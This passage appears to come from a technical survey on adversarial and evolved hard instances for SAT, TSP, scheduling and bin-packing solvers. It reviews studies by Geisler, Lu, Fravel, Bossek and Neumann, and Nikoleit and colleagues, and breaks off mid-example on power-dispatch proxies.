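Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the optimal tour, and detour(P, Q) is smaller than the detour for any other pair of cities. Then the optimal tour of the enlarged map is the old tour with Z inserted between P and Q.

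To prove this, take any rival tour of the enlarged map and call the cities on either side of Z in it R and S. Remove Z and join R directly to S. The result is a tour of the original cities, so its length is at least the old optimum, opt. Putting Z back adds detour(R, S), and therefore

length of the rival ≥ opt + detour(R, S) ≥ opt + detour(P, Q).

The right-hand side is the length of the proposed tour, so no other tour can be shorter. The condition has to cover all pairs of cities, including pairs far apart on the old tour, because another tour could visit Z between any two cities.

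The same argument shows that if the starting tour is only nearly optimal, as tours from LKH may be, the insertion does not increase the error. If the starting tour is 0.1 units too long, the new tour is at most 0.1 units too long. An attacker can add several cities by checking each one against all the cities already present, including those added earlier.

The five-city strip, with A (0, 0), B (6, 0), C (12, 0), D (9, 4) and E (3, 4), shows both the rule and a useful shortcut. Placing Z at (6, 3), just below the middle of the leg from D to E, gives a detour of 3.162 + 3.162 − 6 = 0.325 between those two cities. But Z is also close to the straight line from A to D, where the detour is only 0.022, so the basic rule gives no answer.

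Geisler and colleagues let the attacker skip some pairs when the cities lie on a plane. An optimal tour on a plane never crosses itself, so it visits the cities on the outer boundary in their order around it. Two boundary cities that are not next to each other there cannot be the two neighbours of Z. A and D are such a pair, and so are E and C. Of the remaining pairs, D and E have the smallest detour, so the new optimum is 28 + 0.325 = 28.325. (The reasoning needs Z to lie inside the boundary. A city placed outside can push another city off the boundary and take its place between two cities that were not adjacent before.)

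The nearest-neighbour rule does worse on the enlarged map. From A it now visits E, Z, B, D and C before returning, a tour of length 33.16. Its gap to the optimum rises from 14.3% to 17.1%, which can be calculated without searching for the optimum again.

Rounding can invalidate an insertion that is correct with exact distances. Concorde, as Nair and colleagues used it, rounds every distance to a whole number. The leg from (0, 0) to (2, 2) has length 2.83, which rounds to 3. A new city at its midpoint is 1.41 from each end, which rounds to 1, so the route through the new city has length 2, shorter than the direct leg. Nair and colleagues checked for this when they inserted midpoints on 100-city maps, and discarded 42.2% of the insertions because the guarantee no longer held. Their grid was a million units wide, so errors of one unit hardly affect a measured gap, but they matter for a test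 that treats any difference in length as a failure.

On the maps that passed the check, adding a city at a midpoint should not change the best route, since the new city lies on a leg that route already uses. Nair and colleagues did not search for midpoints that would cause failures, yet after they removed the extra city from POMO's new tour, its length differed from that of the old tour on 40.5% of the 100-city maps. When POMO used all eight orientations of each map, the share was still 29%, so the easy fix for rotation helps only partly here.

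### Following the gradient

A white-box search can look for the most damaging changes among those the rules permit. Using gradients for this is difficult because a literal is either in a clause or not, while a gradient describes the effect of small continuous changes. Geisler and colleagues therefore temporarily give fractional strengths to the edges in NeuroSAT's graph of literals and clauses.

1. Write the formula as a table with a row for each literal and a column for each clause, with 1 where the literal occurs and 0 elsewhere. Create a second table of the same size, filled with zeros, to hold the changes.
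2. Let each change take any value from 0 to 1. A change of 0.3 to an absent literal adds an edge of strength 0.3, and a change of 0.3 to a present one weakens its edge to 0.7.
3. Run NeuroSAT on the changed table and compute its loss, which is high when the network favours the wrong verdict. Calculate how the loss responds to each entry, and adjust the changes in the direction that increases it.
4. Restore the limits. Cut values outside the range back to 0 or 1, reduce the changes until their total fits the budget, and cancel any that the rule forbids.
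5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 500 times and keep the version with the highest loss.
6. Turn the fractions back into whole changes. Treat each fraction as a probability and draw 19 random versions of the formula, then make a twentieth from the largest fractions. Keep the version on which the network's loss is highest.

The budget in the main experiments was 5% of the literals for SAT and DEL. For ADC, the attack increased the number of clauses in the formula by 25%.

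City coordinates are continuous, so a map needs no fractional edges. The attack places five new cities at random positions that satisfy the insertion rule, then moves them to increase the network's loss. If a move makes a city break the rule, the attack moves it towards the permitted region in at most three short steps, because there is no simple formula for the nearest permitted position. If this fails, the attack leaves the city out when it next runs the network. It therefore scores the network only on maps whose best tour is known.

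One target was ConvTSP, which assigns each pair of cities a probability that the best tour joins them directly. A greedy procedure then assembles a tour from these probabilities. Geisler and colleagues had trouble computing gradients through the greedy procedure, so they maximised the error in the probabilities and measured the gap afterwards. This makes the attack weaker than it could be, since probabilities with large errors can still produce a fairly short tour.

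### What the attacks achieved

NeuroSAT was extremely fragile on satisfiable formulas. Adversarial changes to 0.2% of the literals, or two in a formula with 1,000, pushed its recall (the share of satisfiable formulas it recognises) below 50%. When up to 5% of the literals could be changed, recall fell below 20%. Random changes over the same range had almost no effect.

The first gradient step causes most of the drop in accuracy. It lowered accuracy on satisfiable formulas from 79% to 26%, while a single random change of the same size lowered it only to 74%. Random search can find equally damaging changes, but slowly. To match the loss from the SAT attack, it needed an average of 1,257 attempts at a 1% budget and 9,532 at 5%, even though Geisler and colleagues stopped each search at 20,000. In one four-variable example, NeuroSAT's confidence that the formula was satisfiable fell from 100%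 to 0.59%, although the original satisfying assignment still worked.

Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack. The DEL attack succeeded in about 30% of cases, and even on larger formulas with 50 to 100 variables, accuracy barely fell below 50%. This fits NeuroSAT's usual behaviour, since it rarely outputs "satisfiable" before it has found a satisfying assignment, which an unsatisfiable formula does not have.

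The changed formulas are not hard in general. Geisler and colleagues timed two conventional SAT solvers, Glucose and MiniSAT, on 100 formulas before and after each attack. Both solved the unsatisfiable formulas faster after the attack. For DEL, Glucose's average time fell from 0.19 to 0.03 milliseconds. On satisfiable formulas, Glucose took about as long as before and MiniSAT took somewhat longer. Formulas this small are trivial for both programs, so the attack found weaknesses of NeuroSAT.

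The result for tours is much milder. Adding five cities to maps that started with 20 raised ConvTSP's average gap above 2%. Farthest insertion, a simple hand-written method, has a gap of 2.3% on unmodified maps, so this is hardly a collapse. The indirect objective may partly explain the result. The insertion rule also restricts the attack, because each new city must add little length to the existing tour. An attack that starts from a random map therefore probably can't produce the two-row maps on which other networks fail. The same attack did more damage to DTSP, a network that only predicts whether a tour below a given length exists. When such a tour existed, the attack usually made the network wrongly predict that it did not.

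A larger budget does not make these instances invalid. A heavily changed formula still has a correct answer, whereas an image with enough changed pixels no longer shows anything. Geisler and colleagues therefore interpret the budget as the distance between the training and test instances. They also argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict here, because a solver that is right on every instance is also right on every perturbed one. That is true, but it does not establish whether a fast network can come close to such a solver.

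They also hope that perturbations will compensate for a weakness of training data, citing a theorem that any efficient generator of instances with known answers covers only an easier part of an NP-hard problem. Sound perturbations may enlarge that part. But an efficient generator followed by an efficient perturbation is itself an efficient generator, so the theorem still applies. A network that withstood perturbations from all three SAT rules could still fail on formulas that none of the rules can produce.

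### When the optimum can only improve

For many problems, nobody has found a rule that gives the exact new optimum after an instance is changed. In *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) require only that a change cannot make the optimum worse. They count an attack as successful if the solver's result gets worse. The framework appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2023 under the name *ROCO*.

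Let x be the original instance and x′ the changed one. If opt(x′) ≤ opt(x) and the solver's cost has risen, then the distance between the solver's cost and the optimum must have grown. The same holds for the optimality gap, with a lower bound on the increase:

gap(M, x′) − gap(M, x) ≥ (cost(M, x′) − cost(M, x)) / opt(x).

Proving degradation requires only the two costs, which come from running the solver twice. The size of the gap stays unknown, and even the original instance doesn't have to be solved exactly.

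A scheduling rule can do worse when a restriction is removed from the problem. Suppose two machines must complete jobs of 1, 2, 2 and 4 hours, and both 2-hour jobs have to wait for the 1-hour job to finish. Whenever a machine is free, the shortest-job-first rule starts the shortest available job. It therefore starts with the 1-hour and 4-hour jobs, then runs both 2-hour jobs on the machine that finished the 1-hour job, and completes everything in 5 hours. If one of the 2-hour jobs no longer has to wait, the rule starts with that job and the 1-hour job. This delays the 4-hour job until hour 2, so the schedule takes 6 hours, 20% longer than before. The optimum is still 5 hours, since two machines cannot complete 9 hours of work in 4 hours.

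Lu and colleagues applied this idea to 14 combinations of solver and problem. They attacked the solvers with black-box searches. The strongest attack is usually a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the changes. The table shows how much solution quality falls under that attack on the smallest instances of each problem, measured as the increase in objective value for the first two problems and the decrease in weight covered for the others.

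| Problem | Permitted change | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 50 dependent jobs | Remove a dependency | Shortest job first 1.4%, critical path 9.3%, Tetris 14.2% |
| Tours of 20 cities with one-way distances | Halve a distance | Nearest neighbour 12.9%, furthest insertion 8.6%, LKH 0.1%, MatNet 0.6% |
| Maximum coverage (choose a limited number of sets to cover the most weight) | Add an element to a set | Greedy 1.5%, CBC 30.0%, SCIP 4.6%, Gurobi 1.1% |
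| Coverage with a limit on unwanted elements | Add a wanted element to a set | Local search 0.9%, greedy average 4.8%, Gurobi 24.4% |

The result for Gurobi, a leading commercial exact solver, attracted the most attention. Lu and colleagues report a loss of over 20% in their abstract, a figure that comes from the smallest instances of the last problem, with a time limit of one second. On the two larger sizes, with limits of two and five seconds, Gurobi lost 12.5% and 11.8%. On ordinary maximum coverage, it lost between 1.1% and 1.5%. Without a limit, Gurobi would eventually find the optimum, and Lu and colleagues show that it takes longer to do so on the attacked instances. The loss of over 20% therefore mostly reflects slower solving, which is a different failure from a network returning a bad tour.

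The average may also depend on a few extreme cases. On some attacked instances, Gurobi found no feasible solution before the limit. The test set for this problem had ten instances, so if those runs count as zero, two or three of them would account for the whole drop.

MatNet is the only neural solver among the 14 pairs. Its loss was 0.6% on 20 cities and 2.0% on 100, compared with 0.1% and 0.6% for LKH. It is somewhat more fragile than LKH, the best heuristic, but much less fragile than the nearest-neighbour rule. One network is weak evidence about learned optimisers in general, and the study is useful for them mainly because its method works on any solver that can be run.

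These figures probably understate the damage. Randomly halving distances shortened LKH's 20-city tours by 2.7% on average, which suggests that the optimum often improves considerably when distances shrink. If the optimum improves and a solver still returns a tour of the same length, its gap grows, but the test does not count this as a failure. Lu and colleagues accept missing such failures so that they never have to calculate an optimum.

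### An attack without a guarantee

Some routing problems have several objectives, such as minimising both distance and travel time. A neural solver for these problems takes a weight for each objective, for instance 70% distance and 30% time, and returns a tour to suit. Running it with many sets of weights gives a range of compromises. Researchers score this range by its hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of the solutions matches or beats, and a larger hypervolume is better.

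Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, attack such solvers one preference at a time, partly to obtain instances for retraining them. For an instance x and a solution π that the network proposes, their loss is

loss(x) = (L(π, x) / b(x)) × log p(π | x).

L is the weighted cost of the solution, b is the average cost of several solutions sampled for the same instance, and p is the probability that the network gives to π. Solutions that are worse than average get a weight above 1, and better ones a weight below 1. Increasing the loss therefore tends to change the instance so that the network prefers its own worse solutions. The update is

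x ← N(x + α × ∇loss(x)),

where ∇loss(x) is the gradient with respect to the instance's data, such as the coordinates of its cities, and α is a step size of 0.01. N is min-max normalisation, which shifts and rescales the data so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Three updates produced the largest gaps in their tuning experiments.

Liu and colleagues compared their attack with ROCO's reinforcement-learning version on three neural solvers and four kinds of problem, including tours with two or three objectives and a knapsack problem with two kinds of value. Their attack was stronger in most cases, producing hypervolume gaps of 7.09% for PMOCO on 100-item knapsack problems and 4.32% for EMNH on 100-customer delivery problems with two objectives. ROCO did better in a few cases, including 100-city tours with three objectives, where it produced a gap of 4.41% for EMNH.

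The comparison is uneven, however, because ROCO may only make changes that cannot worsen the optimum, while the new attack may move every city anywhere. The attack therefore searches a larger set of instances, which can contain worse ones. Liu and colleagues also point out that their instances lower the hypervolume of conventional solvers. The gaps are better evidence than this drop that the instances are hard, because the best achievable hypervolume may have fallen as well.

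Liu and colleagues describe the normalisation as a projection that keeps the instance valid. It keeps the cities inside the unit square, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the best tour. The best tour stays the same if N rescales both axes by the same factor, but can change if N rescales each axis separately. For example, suppose four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, with a fifth at (1, 0.5). The best tour visits the fifth city along one of the long sides, which adds 0.16 to its length, whereas a visit along the short left side would add 1.24. Normalising each axis separately turns the rectangle into a square and moves the fifth city to (0.25, 0.5). A visit along the left side now adds 0.12 and one along the top or bottom adds 0.46, so the best tour has changed.

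For knapsack problems, shifting all the values by the same amount can change the optimum. Suppose a bag has room for either one large item worth 10 or two small ones worth 6 each. The small items are the better choice because they total 12. Subtracting the minimum value, 6, from every item leaves the large item worth 4 and the small ones worth nothing, so the large item becomes the better choice.

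The gradient step moves the cities without any constraint on the optimum, so the guarantee would be lost even if the normalisation that follows were harmless. The normalisation N also does not limit how far an instance can drift from its starting point. Min-max normalisation moves every city whenever the map does not exactly fill the square, whereas a true projection would leave a valid map unchanged.

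Liu and colleagues therefore need a new reference solution for every instance, or a range of solutions when there are several costs. For tours, they run LKH once for each set of weights. On 200 test maps with 100 cities and two costs, that took 3.19 hours, while the neural solvers needed about half a minute. The reference can also be beaten. On delivery problems of the same size, one of their retrained networks achieved a hypervolume 2.23% larger than LKH's. A measured gap of 4% could therefore be smaller than the true gap. Unlike the attacks of Geisler and colleagues, this one does not prove what the best answer is.

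## Black-box search over spaces of instances

A black-box search proposes an instance, runs the solver on it, records a score, and uses the scores so far to choose the next instance. It can start anywhere, whereas the attacks in the previous section each start from one instance and only reach instances related to it. Lu and colleagues used a black-box search, but only among changes that cannot worsen the optimum.

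### Evolved instances

Van Hemert (2006), in *Evolving combinatorial problem instances that are difficult to solve*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce constraint satisfaction, satisfiability and travelling salesman problem (TSP) instances harder than those in popular benchmarks. Van Hemert's *Property analysis of symmetric travelling salesman problem instances acquired through evolution* (2005) describes the method for the TSP. The program starts with 30 random maps of 100 cities and scores each by how much work a heuristic does on it. To make a new map, it picks two parents, favouring hard maps, takes each city's position from one parent or the other, and then moves some cities to random places. It moves about half the cities at first and about one in a hundred near the end. The best map and 29 new ones form the next generation, and the process runs for 600 generations.

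The targets were two versions of Lin–Kernighan, the family of heuristics to which LKH belongs. These heuristics improve a tour by exchanging some of its legs for others, and van Hemert counted the exchanges. Evolving the maps raised the average count from about 131,000 to 1.75 million for the first version, and from about 20,000 to 1.93 million for the second. Each version needed far fewer exchanges on maps evolved against the other version than on maps evolved against itself, but still more than on random maps.

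The evolved maps hardly affected the quality of the tours. The first version's average gap rose only from 0.004% to 0.03%, and it still found the shortest tour on 84.7% of the maps. Van Hemert had searched for maps that required more computation, so finding maps that produce bad tours requires a search that targets tour quality directly.

### Hard instances on demand

Fravel and colleagues turn this kind of search into a standard five-step procedure. They propose that every experimental paper on a new algorithm should report the hardest instances that a fixed-budget search can find for it, alongside the usual benchmark results.

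1. **Encode the instances.** The searcher describes an instance as a list of numbers, each between fixed limits, and writes a decoder that turns any such list into a valid instance. The set of permitted lists is called a box. For 20 cities, the list holds the 190 distances between them. For a formula with 1,000 clauses of three literals, it holds 3,000 whole numbers, each standing for one literal.
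2. **Calibrate the size.** The searcher picks a size at which the solver needs 100 to 200 milliseconds for a random instance. With shorter times, measurement noise would swamp the differences. With longer ones, tens of thousands of runs would take too much computing time.
3. **Screen twenty optimisers.** These come from Nevergrad, a library of several hundred optimisers that need no gradients. Each gets two runs of 15,000 evaluations.
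4. **Escalate.** The two or three most successful families of optimiser get five runs of 100,000 evaluations.
5. **Re-measure.** The searcher times the best instances again on one reference machine, using random seeds for the solver that played no part in the search.

The optimisers differ in how they use past scores. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards those that scored well. Researchers also use it to search the inputs of image generators for pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Differential evolution makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two old ones to a third. Fravel and colleagues chose the twenty optimisers by running up to 256 on seven encodings and keeping every one that ranked in the top three on any encoding. They screened several families because no single family did best on every encoding.

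The last step matters because Concorde makes random choices, and a search can select instances on which those choices happened to be unlucky. One 20-city instance appeared hard mostly for this reason. It took Concorde 9.97 seconds on the seven seeds used during the search, but 1.31 seconds on 23 new seeds.

### Results on four problems

Fravel and colleagues tested the procedure on SAT, the TSP, the Hamiltonian cycle problem and flow-shop scheduling. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a route along the links of a graph can visit every node once and return to its start. In flow-shop scheduling, every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. The table compares the hardest instance from the guided search with the hardest from random sampling, with times in seconds. The SAT experiment had no separate set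 of new seeds.

| Problem | Guided, search seeds | Guided, new seeds | Random, search seeds | Random, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 200 variables | 12.0 | – | 0.47 | – |
| TSP, 20 cities | 13.5 | 7.99 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 nodes | 1.12 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs, 5 machines | 238.6 | 235.3 | 4.50 | – |

The flow-shop result is the most impressive. IBM's CP Optimizer needed 238.6 seconds to prove the best schedule optimal for an instance found by guided search, 53 times as long as for the hardest of 100,000 random instances. The random sample was twice the budget of each guided run. The hardest benchmark instance of the same size took 3.8 seconds. The solving time for the guided-search instance barely changed with new seeds, so its difficulty was not due to chance.

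For Hamiltonian cycle, the guided search beat random sampling by a factor of only 3.2 on the search seeds and 1.8 on new seeds. Fravel and colleagues cannot tell whether the small size, the encoding or the budget held the search back, but the encoding did make a difference. The best instance, which took 0.48 seconds on new seeds, came from an encoding that gives every pair of nodes a score and links the pairs below a threshold. The best instance from an encoding with a yes or no for each pair took 0.32 seconds.

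Experts can still design harder instances by hand. Of 40 small TSP instances (10 to 76 cities) that researchers had designed to defeat Concorde's method, 23 took more than 60 seconds to solve. The evolved SAT formula was harder than 78% of the 498 competition formulas of similar size, but those that were at least as hard all came from families built by experts or special generators.

The four studies used about 184,000 processor-hours, largely because they included the trial of 256 optimisers. Fravel and colleagues estimate that the recommended version takes a few hundred to a few thousand processor-hours per problem. The work is easy to divide among many machines, but evaluations get slower as the search succeeds, because it is looking for instances that slow the solver down.

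### Portfolio hardness

A solver may be slow on an instance because of a weakness that no other solver shares. To find instances that are hard more generally, a searcher can score each one by its portfolio hardness, the time taken by the fastest of several solvers:

hardness(x) = min(time(S1, x), …, time(Sk, x)).

One classic formula encodes the claim that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no hole shared. The solver MiniSat can't refute it in 60 seconds. A solver that detects that the pigeons are interchangeable refutes it in 0.009 seconds, so the formula's portfolio hardness is at most 0.009. On the evolved SAT formula in the table, the portfolio's three solvers took 12.0, 17.8 and more than 60 seconds, so its portfolio hardness is 12.0.

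The guarantee covers only the solvers in the portfolio. March, a solver outside it, solved the same formula in 0.63 seconds. Fravel and colleagues then ran another search against four solvers, including march. The hardest formula it found took each of them at least 1.36 seconds, over 130 times as long as a typical random formula by the same measure.

An instance evolved against a single solver, rather than a portfolio, is sometimes hard for other solvers too. CP-SAT also ran for more than 60 seconds on a flow-shop instance with eight jobs and four machines that was evolved against CP Optimizer alone. But a smaller instance evolved against CP-SAT took that solver 18.2 seconds and CP Optimizer only 0.33 seconds.

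For trained networks, the equivalent score would be the smallest gap among several networks. Maximising it would favour maps on which all the networks fail, perhaps because they were all trained on uniformly scattered cities, over maps that only expose a quirk of one network. Someone who plans to use one particular network would do better to attack that network alone, since its quirks are part of the risk.

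### Attacking a learned optimiser instead

An instance that is slow for Concorde can still be easy for a heuristic, as the 20-city champion of Fravel and colleagues confirms. They ran 2-opt, a simple local search that exchanges pairs of legs, from 300 starting tours, and 262 of the runs ended within 1% of the optimum. (Another champion, with a wider range of distances, was less easy, with 86 of 300 runs ending within 1%.)

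To attack a network that builds tours, the searcher scores instances by optimality gap instead of time. The search algorithms can stay the same because they accept any score that a program can measure reliably. The search space now has two coordinates for each city, and every evaluation runs a reference solver as well as the network. Maximising the gap predates neural solvers, and Bossek and Neumann (2022), in *Exploring the Feature Space of TSP Instances Using Quality Diversity*, trace it to searches that evolved small instances against classical approximation algorithms and local search.

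The reference solver adds to the running time. At the speeds that Sui and colleagues measured for 100 cities, one run of 100,000 evaluations would take about eleven hours on one machine, with more than half of that time going to the reference tours. Larger maps can greatly reduce the number of evaluations possible in a given time. When Bossek and Neumann compared two leading heuristics on 500-city maps, each evaluation required one run of Concorde and three runs of each heuristic, and a 48-hour search completed only about 2,000 steps.

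A second heuristic can replace the exact solver, because its tour is never shorter than the optimum. If H is any other heuristic, then

gap(M, x) ≥ cost(M, x) / cost(H, x) − 1.

Bossek and Neumann's experiments on 100-city maps illustrate this bound, although their aim was to compare heuristics rather than measure gaps. They compared farthest insertion with nearest insertion, which repeatedly takes the city closest to the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least length. In the best case, the tours from farthest insertion were 0.53 times as long as those from nearest insertion. The nearest-insertion tours must therefore have been at least 89% longer than the optimum on average. A classical theorem shows that they can be at most 100% longer, so the search came close to the worst case without computing an optimal tour.

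The choice of reference also affects where the search goes. If the reference is a heuristic, the search avoids maps on which both methods fail. If it is a theoretical minimum, the search may drift towards instances where this minimum is unusually far below the optimum, so researchers should solve the final instances exactly.

In *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*, Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026) reduce the amount of exact solving in another way. They rank candidates with a fast approximate score and, at regular intervals, compute the exact score for only the most promising. Every value they report comes from an exact solver, so a poor approximation can waste computation but can't produce a false result.

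The network's training size is now a better basis for choosing instance size than running time, because a failure on a much larger map might only reflect the size. Repeated timings are also unnecessary, and a network that always takes its most probable step returns the same tour every time, so the search cannot exploit a lucky seed. The nearest equivalent to testing on new seeds is to retrain the network from a different random start and check whether it fails on the same maps. If it does not, the failures are specific to one training run. They still matter to anyone using that network but reveal little about the method.

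### Mapping failures with instance space analysis

Finding one instance on which an algorithm performs very badly does not show whether such instances are rare or common. Instance space analysis, which Smith-Miles and Muñoz (2023) explain in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, maps instances according to their structure. The researcher computes features of each instance, such as its size and density, and runs several algorithms on every instance. Software then selects the features most closely related to performance and combines them into two coordinates, which place each instance on a plane. An algorithm's footprint is the region where it probably performs well.

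The limits of each feature also set a boundary beyond which no instance can exist. If an area inside the boundary is empty, the benchmark lacks instances of some possible kind. The researcher can choose a target point in that area and use a genetic algorithm to evolve instances towards it.

Sharman and Hassini (2025), in *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem*, drew such a map for 6,138 graphs and five solvers, including the graph neural network HGS. Five of their 35 features determined the layout. The exact program MOMC was the best solver on 74.7% of the graphs, and HGS was best on none. One edge of the map held very few graphs.

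The footprint depends heavily on what counts as good performance. Sharman and Hassini divided each solver's relative running time by its relative clique size, so a quick poor answer could beat a slow good one. On a separate test graph with 945 nodes, HGS ranked first with a clique of 32 nodes, although another solver had found one of 45, because HGS took only 42 of the 1,800 seconds allowed. A map based on this measure would mark that result as a success, when a search for bad solutions should count it as a failure. Sharman and Hassini suggest requiring a minimum clique size, but plotting the gap alone would be simpler for finding failures.

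### Keeping the worst instance of every kind

Quality-diversity search fills in such a map as it goes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as a search for a collection of solutions that are individually good and collectively diverse. When the aim is to find failures, the "solutions" are instances and a "good" one is an instance on which the solver does badly. Bossek and Neumann adapted the best-known version, MAP-Elites, to TSP maps:

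1. Choose two structural features and divide their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. Create a random map, compute its features and store it in the matching cell.
3. Pick a random occupied cell, copy its map and alter the copy.
4. Compute the features and the score of the altered map. If its cell is empty, store it. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever map has the worse result for the solver.
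5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a search alters a map with a gap of 3%, and the new map has a gap of only 1% but has features that no earlier map had. An ordinary evolutionary search would discard the new map, but MAP-Elites keeps it. Further changes to it may lead to a bad failure that could not have been reached by making the gap larger at every step.

Bossek and Neumann used features based on distances between cities. For one feature, they drew one-way links from each city to its five nearest neighbours and counted the groups within which every city can be reached from every other. Another came from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the cities. To compare the searches fairly, they ran each for a million evaluations and stored the results in the same kind of grid.

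The quality-diversity search looked for maps that favour nearest insertion over farthest insertion, and on the grid with these two features it filled 1,780 cells on average. A standard search, which repeatedly altered a single map, filled 268. The quality-diversity search filled 805 cells when it only moved cities at random, without more drastic changes such as pulling all the cities in some circle towards its centre.

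The standard search usually found a slightly more extreme single map than quality diversity did, because it used its whole budget on a few kinds of map. Its best ratio in the comparison above was 0.53, while quality diversity reached 0.56 on one pair of features, which lowers the proven gap from 89% to 79%. The standard search is therefore better for finding only the worst case, and the grid is better for learning which kinds of map cause trouble. *Synthesising Diverse and Discriminatory Sets of Instances using Novelty Search* combines the two aims by scoring each instance with a weighted sum of its novelty and its effect on the solvers.

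An empty cell may mean that no map can have that combination of features, or that the search has not found such a map yet. In Bossek and Neumann's experiments, the search took more than 800,000 steps to fill some cells.

### Structural measures as search axes

Nearest-neighbour density would make a good axis for such a grid. Computing it requires the optimal tour, which was a drawback when it was used as a predictor. In a search for large gaps, the reference solver has already found that tour, so the density takes almost no extra computation. For 100 cities, ignoring ties, the density can have only 101 values, and each could have its own row in the grid.

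A second axis could help separate density from scale as explanations for the failures on Li and Zhang's maps. With density on one axis and optimal tour length on the other, a searcher could compare maps that differ in density but not scale, and vice versa. If the gap rose as tours got shorter at every density, scale would be the better explanation. The grid would still not prove a cause, since maps in different cells could differ in ways that neither axis measures.

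*Graph Instance Landscapes* (2026) reports that shortest-path algorithms often performed differently on graphs with similar features, partly because the features did not fully capture the effect of size. A single bad instance in a cell is therefore no evidence that the rest of the cell is bad. This is easy to forget with MAP-Elites, which keeps only the worst map it has found for each cell. To learn how common a failure is, a searcher can generate many new maps with the same features and report their average gap.

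### Searching over programs that print instances

The searches above store an instance as a list of numbers, whereas the one in *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) stores it as a short program that prints the list. It builds on FunSearch, one of the systems that use a language model to evolve heuristics written as programs. Here the heuristic stays fixed and the search evolves programs that produce instances the heuristic handles badly, while systems such as *ACEvo* (2025) evolve instances and heuristics together. In the paper's full method, Co-FunSearch, people then simplify the best programs and either prove something about their output or return them to the language model for further improvement.

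One target was the best-fit rule for bin packing. The attacker chooses the item sizes, but the items arrive in random order. The score is the average number of bins that best-fit uses over 10,000 random orders, divided by the fewest bins possible. The highest ratio previously known was 1.3.

| Method | Ratio | Item sizes, for bins of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Local search on a list of numbers | 1.478 | 13 different sizes from 0.003 to 0.540 |
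| FunSearch | 1.497 | seven of 0.114, five of 0.08, one of 0.2, one of 0.6 |
| Human refinement | approaches 1.5 | m items of 1/m and m + 1 items of 1/(m + 1) |

FunSearch began with a program that printed the sizes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. In the best program it found, the language model had split one item into seven equal parts and another into five. Nikoleit and colleagues noticed the repetition, reduced the program to two groups of equal items, and proved that the ratio approaches 1.5 as m grows.

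For the proof, we can multiply all sizes by m(m + 1), so that the bins have size m(m + 1), the m large items have size m + 1 and the m + 1 small items have size m. The best packing exactly fills one bin with the large items and another with the small ones. The first m items to arrive always fit into one bin, so best-fit puts them all there. If they include both sizes, that bin can never be exactly full, because m and m + 1 have no common factor. All the items together fit into two bins only if both are full, so best-fit then needs a third. As m grows, the probability that the first m items include both sizes approaches 1, so the ratio approaches 3/2.

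The exact ratio can be worked out too. The chance that the first m items are all alike is

p = (m + 2) / C(2m + 1, m),

where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of 2m + 1. In that case best-fit uses two bins, and otherwise it uses three, so the ratio is (3 − p)/2. With m = 2, this gives 1.3, the same as the earlier record. With m = 3 it gives 1.43, and with m = 6 about 1.498. Nobody yet knows the true worst case for random order, but earlier work proves that it is at most 1.7.

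### Why a program can generalise

The local search came within 0.022 of the limit, so its list is almost as bad for best-fit as the refined one. But its 13 sizes describe only one instance and don't show how to construct a larger one. The program with m in it describes a family, which made a proof for instances of all sizes possible.

Patterns are also easier to find by searching over programs. The local search altered every size by an independent random amount, so it would almost never produce six equal items, and its next step would make them unequal again. In a program, one small edit can split an item into six equal parts. Short programs can't list many unrelated numbers, so searching over them favours instances with repetition and symmetry, which people can often analyse.

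Writing an instance as code does not guarantee any of this, because a program that only prints a list of arbitrary numbers is equivalent to a vector. When FunSearch started from a program like that, the language model mostly changed the numbers. The search made better progress from a program with a loop, although that program's first score was lower.

FunSearch's advantage over local search was greater on other problems. For a rounding method that decides where to place fuel cans along a circular road, the worst ratio previously known was 2. Local search reached 2.11, FunSearch 3.05 and human refinement 4.65. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each local search ran for only three minutes on a list of fixed length, while FunSearch could use a language model and output longer lists. Nikoleit and colleagues also report failures, including a question about k-means clustering on which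 their method did not rediscover the known bound.

Ajwani and colleagues found that people played a similar role in a search that did not use programs. The method alternates local search with a transformer that learns from the best instances so far and proposes new ones. One problem was to hit every square in a set of equal squares with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. The researchers looked for sets where the minimum number of lines is much larger than the estimate from a standard relaxation, which allows fractions of a line. The automatic search raised the best known ratio from 3/2 to 20/13, or about 1.54, then stopped improving even with more time. After the researchers gave it a staircase-shaped pattern to start from, the search reached 14/9, or about 1.56.

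Patterns that extend to larger sizes would be especially useful against learned optimisers, because they reduce the need for a reference solver. Julstrom (2009), in *Evolving heuristically difficult instances of combinatorial problems*, points out that the need for exact solutions limits an evolutionary search to small instances, but that these can reveal misleading structures to copy into larger ones. If the pattern also determines the best solution, as the two full bins do, the searcher can measure the gap at any size by running only the learned optimiser.

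Li and Zhang's two-row maps are a pattern of this kind, but they become easy at larger sizes if the distance between the rows stays fixed. A program that sets this distance to 2/n would avoid the problem, and a search that scored each program at several sizes would favour it over one with a fixed distance.

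## Computing the worst case exactly

For some learned optimisers, an exact program can prove that no worse instance exists, which a black-box search cannot do. Researchers have developed this approach furthest for power dispatch, where the proxy is a fairly small network. A common simplified version of the dispatch problem, DC optimal power flow, is a linear program, meaning that its costs and limits are linear in the generators' outputs.

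### Turning a network into constraints

Take a grid with two generators. Generator A costs $10 per megawatt-hour and can produce at most 80 MW. Generator B costs $30 and can cover any demand. Demand d is between 60 and 100 MW. The cheapest dispatch uses A for the first 80 MW and B for the rest. Suppose a trained proxy instead sets

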